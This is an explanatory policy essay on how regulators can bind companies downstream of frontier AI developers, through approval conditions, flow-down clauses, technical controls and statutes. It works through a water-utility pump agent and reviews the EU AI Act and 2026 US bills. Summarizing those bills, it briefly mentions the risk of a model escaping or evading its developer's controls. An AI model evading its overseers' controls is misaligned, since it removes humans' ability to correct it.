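# Binding companies that build on frontier AI models through approval conditions and contracts

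## Companies that build on a frontier model, and how a rule can reach them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Few companies train such models, and most businesses that use one did not help make it. The company that trains a model is its developer, and any business that uses or builds on someone else's model is a downstream company. Downstream companies often reach the model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends a request to the model, which runs on servers operated by the developer or a cloud company and returns an answer. An API customer never receives the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and the model runs on.

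A government that wants to regulate frontier models will find it easiest to start with the developers, who are few and easy to find. It could license the company or approve the model. A regulator would grant a developer license to a company after reviewing matters such as how it guards its weights, tests its models and reports incidents. A model approval would cover one model, after the regulator had assessed what that model can do and what safeguards surround it, and a successor would need its own approval. Similarly, under EU medicines law, a drug maker needs a permit to manufacture and a separate authorization for each drug. The regulator can attach approval conditions to either kind of permission, and the holder must meet those conditions to keep it.

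A condition in a developer license can cover everything the developer sells for as long as it holds the license, while a condition in a model approval covers only that model. A customer that switches to an older model from the same developer may therefore no longer be bound by the approval condition.

A company that only calls the model through an API neither trains nor releases a frontier model, so it needs and holds neither permission, much as a clinic that prescribes a drug needs no marketing authorization for it. If the company misuses the model, it has no permission that the regulator could suspend. Lawmakers could require users to seek permission too, but that would place a duty on the users themselves and create thousands of applicants instead of a handful.

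### Where the law stands in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, assigns duties by role along the supply chain; the Union does not license frontier developers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the companies into four groups: those that provide the underlying model, those that fine-tune it (train it further, often on specialized data), those that integrate it into a product, and those that use the product in their work. Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, whether or not they are based in the Union, according to the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

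The Act's most demanding rules for products concern high-risk AI systems, which it permits but regulates heavily because of their intended purpose. Those rules do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them by 16 months for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and by 12 months for the products in Annex I, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

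In the United States, mandatory approval is only a proposal. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the MONITOR Act, one of three frontier AI proposals in Congress, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They call this a licensing regime, although the approval would apply to models rather than developers.

What happens in practice is less clear. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it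 by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, after six companies had signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, Duball described American policy as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Yet in October Conner (2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Without the framework's text, outsiders can hardly judge how free a developer is to refuse.

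The order's release framework deals with developers and their trusted partners. Elsewhere, the order directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to make it easier for local utilities to obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate, but it gives the utilities no duties.

### A pump agent at a water utility

Suppose a developer supplies its model to a cloud platform. A software company uses the model there, through the API, to build an agent, which is a program in which the model chooses steps and carries them out. A water utility buys the agent and runs it to read tank levels, water pressure and electricity prices and adjust the pumps. Suppose also that a regulator wants a rule that a human operator in the utility's control room must confirm any command that would take the pressure outside a set range.

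| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it has signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, and where the model tends to fail | The model's training and built-in refusals; which platforms may offer it | A supply contract with the cloud platform |
| Cloud platform | Who holds the account and how heavily the customer uses the model | Access to the model, and any filters the platform adds | Contracts with the developer and the software company |
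| Software company | The agent's design, its instructions and the purpose for which it is on sale | Which commands the agent can send, and when it must stop and ask | Contracts with the cloud platform and the utility |
| Water utility | Its pumps, pipes and staff, and what a pressure drop would do to the town | Whether the agent runs, who supervises it, and the limits in the pump controllers | A contract with the software company |

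Each company has a contract only with those next to it in the supply chain, which is common when a cloud platform hosts the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a company building a high-risk system on a hosted model has a contract with the platform but may have none with the model's developer. The software company might still have a contract with the developer if the platform makes its customers accept the developer's terms too. The utility is one step further away, and the developer may not know it exists.

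Agents often call on outside services while running, and Schnurr observes that the operator of such a service may not know that a high-risk system is using it. If the pump agent consults a public weather forecast to predict demand, the forecaster gains some influence over the pumps without having signed any agreement. A company may also fine-tune a model only once, while the documents and data that an agent looks up can change every day. The developer's test results may therefore be accurate for the model but a poor guide to how the agent behaves in use.

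Teichmann argues that duties should follow control and foreseeability, among other things, so the company that can prevent or foresee a harm should answer for it. On that view, the developer should deal with weaknesses that appear wherever the model is used, but it cannot put a person at the utility's console. The confirmation rule needs the software company to build the pause into the agent and the utility to staff the control room with someone competent to say no. Neither of them would hold a license or an approval.

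Whether the AI Act would treat this agent as high-risk depends on the purpose the software company gives it. The Act's high-risk uses include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water. Under Recital 7 of the July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. An agent meant to keep the mains from bursting therefore has a safety function, while one meant solely to cut the electricity bill does not, even if both adjust the same pumps with much the same code.

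### Who "deploys" and who is a deployer

In ordinary technical English, developers deploy a model when they release it. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", covers what developers do before release. The software company's engineers would also say they deploy the agent when they move it onto live servers.

The AI Act uses "deployer" for a different party. Under Article 3(4), as Teichmann sets out, a deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, which in the example is the water utility. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The software company is the provider of an AI system and, because it has built another company's model into that system, also a downstream provider. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a utility that wrote its own agent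 for its pumps would be both provider and deployer. The word "provider" is also ambiguous, because people call any hosting company a cloud provider, whether or not it is a provider under the Act.

A drafter who overlooks this can bind the wrong company. For example, an American reader may take "deployers must test the model for dangerous capabilities" as an instruction to the developer, which has the staff and the access to do such tests. Under the AI Act's definitions, the requirement applies to the waterworks.

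### Five routes to the software company and the utility

The simplest route is a direct duty, which the law places on the company itself regardless of its contracts. Article 26 of the AI Act, for example, requires deployers of high-risk systems to arrange human oversight, follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and suspend use if the system poses a risk. A public authority enforces such duties against the company, here the utility, without needing the developer's help, but it has to find and inspect a great many companies. The duties also apply only to the categories the legislature has defined, so if the pump agent is not high-risk, Article 26 does not require the utility to put anyone in charge of overseeing it.

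A downstream company can also meet a legal test that makes it a provider because of its own actions. Suppose the utility had bought a general office assistant and then used it to keep water pressure safe. Schnurr reads Article 25(1) of the Act as likely to make such a deployer the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's obligations. Under Article 25(2), the original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information. Fine-tuning can similarly make a company the provider of a model, although Teichmann considers the threshold unclear and wants further guidance. The public authority enforces the resulting duties against the downstream company, which takes them on without applying for or signing anything and may not notice that its position has changed.

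An approval condition binds only the developer. The regulator could approve the model on condition that the developer supplies it for waterworks only to customers who accept the confirmation rule. If the utility then lets the agent run unsupervised, the regulator has no case against the utility, and it can proceed against the developer only if the developer has broken the condition. Its heaviest sanction, suspending the approval, could cut off every customer of the model, including those that kept the rule, so a regulator will hesitate to use it over a breach at one control room.

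Contracts can reach further down the chain, one link at a time. The obstacle is privity, the rule that, with exceptions, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it. The software company can hold the utility to the contract they signed, but the developer and the regulator generally cannot, because they are not parties to it. Many legal systems let two parties give an outsider the right to enforce their contract, but are far less willing to let them impose a duty on an outsider who never agreed to it.

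Companies work around privity with flow-down clauses, which oblige a customer to impose the same term on its own customers. The developer writes the confirmation rule into its contract with the cloud platform, along with an obligation to pass it on. The platform imposes both on the software company, which puts the rule in its contract with the utility. The utility then owes the duty to the software company, not the developer.

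If the software company leaves the clause out, the utility has not agreed to the rule. The platform can act against the software company, but the developer may have no claim against anyone, since the platform passed the clause on as agreed. Even if every contract includes the clause, when the utility ignores the rule, the software company has the clearest right to act, but it would have to take on a paying customer for the sake of a developer it may never have dealt with.

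A technical control limits what the service will do. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, the platform can screen traffic or close an account, and the software company can write the agent to hold any command outside the pressure range until an operator confirms it. Whoever runs that part of the service enforces the limit on its users immediately, without going to court. The best place for the control depends on the rule. A trained refusal is a poor fit for a rule about water pressure, because a simulated pump and a real one may look identical in the text the model receives. The software company's code and the utility's controllers work with the actual readings. Upstream control also ends if the developer publishes the weights because, as Teichmann notes, the developer then gives up direct control over what others do with the model.

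A regulator usually cannot operate such a control itself, but the law can require a company to install one. EU lawmakers did this in the July amendment for systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce intimate images of people without their consent. A provider may not put such a system on the market without reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 in the Official Journal of the European Union lists refusal training, content filtering and abuse detection as examples. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such images.

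The law can also require companies to make contracts. Schnurr explains that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the pump agent were high-risk, such an agreement would help the software company meet its own obligations, but it would not restrict the utility. An approval condition could require the developer to pass restrictions down the same chain, starting with its contract with the cloud platform. Whether the confirmation rule applied in the control room would then depend on the wording of that condition and on two further contracts that the developer does not sign.

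## Writing approval conditions that reach companies without a license

In the pump example, the regulator can give orders only to the developer, so an approval condition has to describe something the developer does. If the condition read "water utilities must keep a human operator in charge", a developer accused of breaching it could answer that it doesn't run a water utility, and it would probably win. The drafter has to replace the rule about how utilities operate with one about what the developer sells, checks, records or stops supplying.

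### What the developer must do

The lightest kind of condition requires the developer to include a term, here the confirmation rule with a flow-down clause, in its contract with the cloud platform. The regulator can check this by reading the contract. However, the developer complies just by including the term, regardless of what happens at the waterworks, so the condition mostly helps with customers who would follow the rule if they knew about it.

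A duty to verify requires more of the developer, and the drafter has to define verification. The developer could collect a signed statement from the software company, which is easy to get but reveals little about the utility. It could ask for a test on a simulated pump, in which the agent tries to send a command outside the pressure range and has to wait. A successful test shows that the pause exists in the version tested. Only a person in the control room can find out whether the operator reads the screen before pressing "confirm", and a developer whose model runs in hundreds of towns will not visit them all.

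How well a duty to report breaches works depends on what the developer has to know and when the reporting period starts. A developer that must report only the breaches it knows about has a reason not to look for them. The drafter can remove that incentive by extending the duty to breaches the developer would have found if it had made the required checks. Under a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated in Congress, an evaluator that finds an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), those 72 hours would start when the evaluator finishes its assessment. An evaluator that noticed the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could then wait five weeks and still meet the deadline. For breaches by customers, the reporting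 period should start when the developer first has good reason to suspect one.

The regulator may also require the developer to cut off offenders. But the developer supplies the platform, not the utility directly, and if it stops, every customer on the platform loses the model. If the platform instead closes the software company's account, every utility that bought the agent loses it, including those that kept an operator at the console. The condition should therefore specify which company loses access. It should also require the utility to have a way of running the pumps without the agent, because suddenly losing control software is hazardous too.

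The most demanding condition makes the developer responsible for a result, namely that no command outside the pressure range reaches a pump without a person's confirmation. The regulator then does not have to prescribe a method. But the developer does not write the agent's code or the utility's staff rota, so it cannot guarantee that result. Its safest response would be to stop supplying waterworks. A regulator may accept that if it prefers no use to unsafe use, but if it wants utilities to have the technology, it should require results only in the parts of the service that the developer runs, such as the model's refusals.

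What counts as a breach of any duty depends on the verb the drafter uses. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, a large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that published a framework but didn't follow it would break that law. If the bill had said only "adopt", the same developer would have a decent defense.

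### Which customers the condition covers

The word "customer" is a poor choice in a condition about waterworks, because the developer's only customer in the example's chain is the cloud platform. A condition that applies to "the holder's customers" would require the developer to do something about the platform but not about the software company or the utility.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" is wider and a better place to start. It covers making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or "combination with other software", which describes the pump agent well. Read literally, it would also cover the software company's sale of the agent to the utility. But this gives the software company no duties under the bill, because the framework duties fall on large frontier developers. A drafter who borrows the definition should add that the condition covers supply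 "directly or through any other company".

Next, the drafter has to decide which of these companies should bear the expensive duties. The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A large developer has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the preceding 36 months; for a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Size is a reasonable guide to which developers can build a dangerous model and pay for an audit, but a poor guide to which customers can do harm. A small town's utility can leave residents without safe water, while a large retailer's chatbot may only recommend the wrong product.

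A better test is what the software can act on. Every company that uses the model could receive the basic terms, and only those whose systems can send commands to physical equipment would have to show that the confirmation step works. To identify those companies, the platform can ask each one what it is building. But a company can later use the same account for a different project, so the condition should also require it to tell the platform when its answer changes.

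### What evidence the developer keeps

A regulator cannot enforce a condition without evidence of what happened. The developer can easily keep its contracts, the platform's confirmation that it passed the terms on, the test records and a log of complaints. But the best evidence is in the utility's control system, which records which command the agent sent, when the operator confirmed it and how the pressure then changed. The developer sees at most the text going into and out of the model.

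It would be safer for each utility to keep its own log than for the developer to collect them all, because a thief who got into the developer's storage could find detailed records of many towns' water operations at once. Each utility would send only a few figures up the chain, such as how many commands the system held, how many the operator rejected and how long each decision took. If an operator confirms 300 held commands in a month, each within two seconds, the regulator has reason to ask for more.

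The regulator also needs a way to get the utility's log, because an approval gives it power over the developer's files but not the utility's. The contracts in the chain therefore have to require the utility to hand over the log on request, and the approval condition has to require the developer to ask for it when the regulator says to. If the utility refuses, the developer can show that it asked, but the regulator still won't have the log.

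### What happens to the approval when a customer breaches

Under a strict rule, any breach at a waterworks puts the developer in breach of its approval, which gives the developer a strong reason to choose customers carefully and an equally strong reason to hide what it finds. Under a rule based on fault, the developer is in breach only if it failed to take one of its own listed steps. It then has less to fear from reporting, but it may do nothing beyond those steps.

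The FRONTIER Act contains a useful middle course, although it concerns auditors rather than customers. Independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department, would assess very large developers. The department's regulations would have to provide that an organization loses its license if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The organization could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure was due to the developer not making that correction.

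The same structure would suit a developer whose customer breaks the rules. The developer would keep its approval if it could prove that it had found the breach, reported it and demanded an adequate correction, and that the customer was to blame for what followed. It could not defend itself by saying that it did not know about the breach. Unlike an auditor, who can only make recommendations, a developer can usually have access withdrawn, so it should also have to show that it used the powers it had.

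A regulator can penalize a breach without withdrawing the whole approval. The official summary of the July bill, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), describes emergency orders by which the Secretary of Commerce could "suspend or restrict" a developer's work on a model or its release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Those orders are for imminent catastrophes, but a regulator could issue similar ones for smaller breaches. For example, it could bar new supply of the model to waterworks through one platform until that platform had fixed its contracts, without restricting the model's other users. That threat is more credible than a threat to switch off the model for everybody.

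### A condition for the pump agent

A first draft for the water utility might look like this, with the time limits as placeholders:

> 1. The holder may supply the model for controlling public water supplies only under contracts that require the waterworks operator to have a competent person confirm any command that would take water pressure outside the operator's set range.
> 2. The holder must require every company through which it supplies the model to impose clause 1 on its own customers and to require them to do the same.
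> 3. Before supply begins, and every 12 months afterwards, the holder must obtain a record of a test in which the system held a command of the kind described in clause 1 until a person confirmed it.
> 4. The holder must report any breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, and must end supply to any company that does not correct a breach within 14 days.
> 5. The holder must keep the contracts, test records and breach reports for five years.

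A software company could easily get around clause 1. The phrase "for controlling public water supplies" ties the clause to what the seller says the product is for, so a company that markets the agent as a way to cut electricity bills can argue that the clause does not apply. The condition should instead depend on what the system can do.

"The range set by the operator" would let the utility set a range so wide that no command falls outside it. "Any command" covers only single commands, so an agent could empty a water tower by sending ten that are each harmless alone. The agent might also have permission to edit the range. The drafter can deal with these problems by requiring a water safety authority to approve the limits, covering a series of commands as well as a single one, and requiring the limits to be placed in equipment that the agent cannot change.

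The confirmation step has weaknesses. An operator could approve a whole night's commands before going home, or sit at the screen and approve everything. The condition's wording can't make a tired person pay attention. If a water main bursts at night, waiting for someone to confirm may make the flood worse, so the condition needs an exception for emergency steps that the utility has worked out in advance.

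Clause 3 treats the agent in use in June as the one tested in January, but the software company may have changed the agent's instructions every week in between. Retesting after each change would be expensive, which is another reason to put the limits in separate equipment, where changes to the agent do not affect them. The time limit in clause 4 starts when the developer learns of a breach, which gives the developer a reason to avoid finding out. The clause also does not specify how the developer can end supply to a company with which it has no contact.

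A second draft of the main clause could read:

> The holder must not supply the model, directly or through another company, for a system that can send commands to the pumps or valves of a public water supply, unless the operator of that supply has agreed in writing that:
>
> (a) equipment that the system cannot alter will hold any command, or series of commands, that would take pressure outside limits approved by the water safety authority;
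>
> (b) a trained person will see the expected effect of each held command and then confirm or reject it, and nobody will confirm commands in advance; and
>
> (c) the system will act without confirmation only to carry out emergency steps that the operator has set down beforehand.
>
> The holder breaches this condition if it knew that the operator had not agreed, or would have known if it had made the checks in clause 3.

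The new version closes most of the gaps in the wording, but the software company can still switch its agent to another developer's model, sometimes by changing a few lines of code. If that developer's approval lacks the condition, or its model needs no approval, the confirmation rule no longer applies to the company. The regulator can prevent the first case by putting the same condition in every approval it grants, but approval conditions can't cover models that don't need approval.

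Nor does the new wording help against a utility that signs and then does as it likes, if the developer has done everything right.

### Drug safety programs and pesticide labels

American regulators have reached users they don't deal with directly in two quite different ways. For some drugs with serious risks, the Food and Drug Administration requires the manufacturer to run a safety program called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). In the stricter programs, the manufacturer must make prescribers and pharmacies enroll before they prescribe or dispense the drug. If the program is deficient, the agency holds the manufacturer responsible. A pharmacy that enrolls takes on the program's requirements, and the program can penalize it by cutting off its access to the drug.

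This is close to the first draft of the pump condition. The approval holder controls supply, and those further down the supply chain accept terms in return for the product. It also has the same weakness, because an enrollment form proves that a doctor agreed to the rules but not that the doctor followed them. To find out whether such a program works, a regulator would have to compare prescriptions with the rules. It would learn very little from counting enrolled doctors, just as an AI regulator would learn very little about control rooms from counting signed contracts.

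Doctors and pharmacists also hold professional licenses, so a separate authority may be able to discipline them for bad practice. The software company that wrote the pump agent has no such license. A REMS-style program for AI would lack that second source of discipline unless the legislature created one.

Pesticide law instead uses a statute to bind users to the conditions set in a product's approval. The Environmental Protection Agency approves a product's label along with the product, and federal law prohibits using the product in a way that is inconsistent with the label. A farmer who sprays a crop in a way the label forbids breaks the law, even if the farmer has no agreement with the manufacturer or the agency.

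A legislature could do the same for AI by making it unlawful to use an approved model in breach of the conditions of use that the regulator set when approving it. The regulator could then take enforcement action against the utility that ignored the confirmation rule, without waiting for the software company to sue its own customer. A regulator cannot create this power by rewording its approval conditions, because the user's duty comes from the statute.

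Neither precedent fully applies to AI models. Software is easier to control in one respect, because a platform can refuse a customer's next API request, while a drug manufacturer cannot take back a pill already swallowed. But a pesticide label can list crops and doses because the product has a limited number of sensible uses. A general-purpose model has more uses than any regulator could list, and a customer can turn a report-writing tool into a pump controller in minutes by changing its instructions and giving it access to the equipment. A binding label for a model would therefore have to focus on a few dangerous uses.

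The user also has to see the label. A farmer can read it on the container, but a utility that buys an agent may not know which model it runs on, and the software company may replace that model during the contract. Punishing the utility for breaking conditions that nobody had shown it would be unfair. A binding label therefore needs a second rule requiring each seller to pass on the current conditions and tell buyers when they change.

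### What four American proposals contain

The main American proposals of 2026 concentrate on the developer. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed place to look for a duty that might reach other companies. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. The bill defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "frontier developer" as an entity that has trained or begun to train one, which leaves out the software company and the utility.

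Fine-tuning makes this less certain. The bill counts the computing power of the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. It is unclear whether a software company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has trained a frontier model itself. Even if it has, the framework duties would probably not apply, because few such companies have spent $1 billion on AI development. But the emergency orders cover frontier developers regardless of spending, so they might apply to a small company that fine-tunes a large model.

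A large developer's framework would have to cover nine matters, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the decision whether to release a model. None of the nine concerns the developer's customers, but a framework could still cover them in two indirect ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and these must address at least the nine matters, so one could argue for adding a rule about customers. A developer could also choose to list customer restrictions among its safeguards. That promise would become enforceable, because the developer must comply with its own framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does.

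That second route would be less durable than an approval condition, which the developer could not rewrite alone. A developer that makes a significant change to its framework has 30 days to publish a justification, so it could drop the restrictions on waterworks and explain why afterwards, provided that the framework still met the department's minimum.

The bill also focuses on catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. A pump agent that misjudges demand and drains a tower would ordinarily fall outside that definition.

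States could regulate some of the deployers that the federal bill leaves out. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) described the June draft that preceded the bill as leaving most deployers outside its direct scope. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, the July version would have overridden state law on three specific functions but still let states regulate deployment. A state could therefore have imposed the confirmation rule on its own waterworks. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version has no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place.

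Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a package of AI safety measures (announcement carried by Targeted News Service). Its approval requirement makes it the closest of the four proposals to the scheme in the pump example. Hashim and colleagues describe the approval and the role of independent verification organizations in it, but no duties for customers. A drafter using the bill for the confirmation rule should check that it gives the regulator an express power to attach conditions on supply and a power to supervise those conditions after release. Without the second power, the regulator would have the most influence before release, when no customer had yet connected the model to a pump.

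The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would give developers a financial reason to set conditions for their customers. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer that might have to pay for a flooded street would want the utility to keep an operator at the console, even if no regulator told the developer to require one.

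How well that works would depend partly on whether a developer that pays for the harm can recover any of the money from the utility. If it can't, the utility has less reason to be careful. The parties could also argue at length over the word "unintended" if the utility had switched off the confirmation step on purpose but had not wanted the flood. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to apply. The sponsors' November statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises civil penalties and calls the proposal a minimum that states may exceed. The proposal's requirements are for "frontier labs", so a state that wanted to bind waterworks would again have to do so itself.

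Anthropic's draft gives a regulator the least basis for setting approval conditions. According to Bot Mutiny, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls. The harm would have to be on much the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models. These terms give the department no approval to which it could attach a condition about waterworks.

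The draft would also override some state laws, and state law could otherwise place a duty on the utility. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible, but after safety advocates objected, it said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

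### The developer as the regulator's deputy

These conditions would make a private developer police other private companies. The developer would decide which utility gets the model and whose explanation to believe, without a public agency's duties to give reasons or hear an appeal. It might also compete with the software company it is supposed to inspect. Jacobs defended the SAFE AI Act by saying that "no industry gets to police itself", and the industry seems unlikely to be better at policing its customers.

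The developer's income makes the objection more serious. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's weaker draft would let developers pay their evaluators, but only if the payment did not depend on the results. A developer that checks its own customers would violate the spirit of both rules, since it earns more when a customer passes and keeps buying. It would also have reason to be more lenient with large customers than with small ones.

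Defenders of such conditions can reply that developers already decide whom to serve and on what terms, mostly at their own discretion. An approval condition replaces some of that discretion with a rule that a public body wrote and published, and voters can hold someone responsible for it. The regulator also needs help from the companies in the supply chain, because they can see the accounts and close them. Without their help, it would have to find for itself every waterworks that uses the model, or make each one register.

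The reply is convincing for tasks that need little judgment. A developer can insert a clause written by the regulator, keep the test records and forward a report, and its commercial interests give it limited room to do these badly. The reply is much less convincing when the developer has to decide whether the utility's operator was competent, or whether a breach was bad enough to justify cutting off a town. The regulator should make those decisions, with a right of appeal for the company that stands to lose access, and the developer should act alone only when waiting would be dangerous. A regulator that adopts this division will need inspectors who understand waterworks, and their salaries will use up much of the saving that made approval conditions attractive.

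## Finding out whom the EU AI Act binds directly

The AI Act assigns duties by role and not through an approval, so a drafter has to know which company has which role. A company can take on a new role by putting its name on a product or using it for a new purpose.

Suppose the water utility is in Portugal and the developer is American. Six questions, in this order, settle most cases:

1. Which company first supplied the model on the EU market? It is normally the provider of the model.
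2. Which company sells the finished system, or puts it into service, under its own name? It is the provider of the system.
3. Which organization uses the system in its work and under its own authority? It is the deployer.
4. Is the system high-risk? If it is not, and nobody makes it so, the duties in Articles 16 and 26 do not apply.
5. Has another company rebranded the system, substantially modified it or given it a new purpose? That company may have replaced the original provider.
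6. Has anyone trained the model further, and with how much computing power? A company that has done a great deal of extra training may be a model provider too.

A product update or a new sales brochure can change the answers, so whoever works them out should write down the date and the product version.

### The starting roles

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission identifies a model's provider. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there, whether as a download, through an API or through a cloud service. The developer did this when its model first became available to European customers through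 the cloud platform, so the developer is the model's provider.

A company that hires another laboratory to train a model and then markets the model under its own name is still the provider. Hosting a model does not normally make a company its provider. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider, and a cloud platform that runs the model for the developer seems to be in the same position as the repository's owner.

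As before, the software company is the provider of the AI system and the utility is the deployer.

### Whether the pump agent is high-risk

An agent meant only to save electricity has no safety function under the July amendment, but it could still push the pressure too high and burst a main. The new definition of a safety component in the Official Journal of the European Union also covers a component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Under that wording, such an agent may be a safety component even if the seller advertises only lower bills.

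The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support the opposite conclusion. Under the draft, AI in critical infrastructure is a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. Systems that only improve efficiency or reduce costs are excluded. The software company could cite the draft, which predates the amendment's adoption, in its defense, but a court would start with the statute.

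The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page suggest that it matters whether the software acts or only advises. A system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic is high-risk, and so is an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, but a system that only warns a power grid's operators of a likely outage is not. The pump agent changes the pressure itself, so it is more like the traffic-light system than the outage-warning system.

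Under the European Commission's draft, the agent stays in the high-risk class even with a human operator, because the class depends on what the system is for. The confirmation rule is a way of complying with the high-risk requirements and cannot replace them. The software company also cannot avoid the class by selling the agent as several harmless modules, since the Commission would assess linked modules together if their combined purpose is high-risk. A separate backup that protects the pipes might help, because under the draft, authorities should take such backups into account. A utility that puts its pressure limits in equipment the agent cannot alter would then have safer pipes and possibly lighter legal duties.

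The draft also limits which customers' systems are high-risk. AI for water supply is high-risk only if a member state has identified the utility as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. A small town's waterworks without that status could run the same agent on the same kind of pumps and have no obligations under Article 26.

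The software company must classify the agent before selling it but may not know which customers have that status. The Commission does not expect utilities to disclose it. It suggests that suppliers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that a utility can demand a compliant system in its purchasing documents without giving the reason. A utility that wants the protection should put that demand in the tender so that it does not rely on the supplier guessing its status.

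### Three ways to take over the provider's duties

A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations, under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

Rebranding a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service is one of three situations in which Article 25(1) makes a company the system's provider. If a regional water group buys the pump agent, gives it the group's name and supplies it to neighboring waterworks, the group becomes the provider even though it has not changed the code. The text does not require a resale, so a utility that puts its own logo on the login screen may also become the provider. Article 25(1) preserves contracts that allocate the obligations differently, but only for rebranding, so a drafter should not assume that a similar clause would work in the other two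 situations.

Another is a substantial modification that leaves the system high-risk. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If the software company assessed the agent only for controlling pumps and the utility's engineers let it control chlorine dosing too, they have probably made such a modification. Moving the pressure limit within a range that the assessment covered does not count as one.

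Gradual change is harder to judge. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, stresses how often AI systems change. A utility that rewrites the agent's instructions every month may never make one change that looks substantial, yet may be running a quite different system after two years. Its engineers should compare each new version with the one the software company assessed, because a comparison with last month's version won't show how much the system has changed in total.

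In the remaining situation, a company changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose the utility bought the agent to cut its electricity bill, but later retires its old pressure alarm and relies on the agent to keep the mains safe. The code is the same, but the utility has given the agent a safety purpose and, if it is a critical entity, has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The evidence would be in the utility's operating procedures and staff training. A lawyer could ask control room staff what would happen if the agent stopped overnight. If a main might burst, the agent probably has a safety purpose, regardless of how it is described in the sales contract.

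In each situation the new provider takes on all the provider obligations in Article 16, including responsibility for the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. The original provider is no longer considered the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) generally requires it to help the new one. Most waterworks would struggle to take over the software company's obligations even with that help, so they should find out whether an action would make them the provider before they take it.

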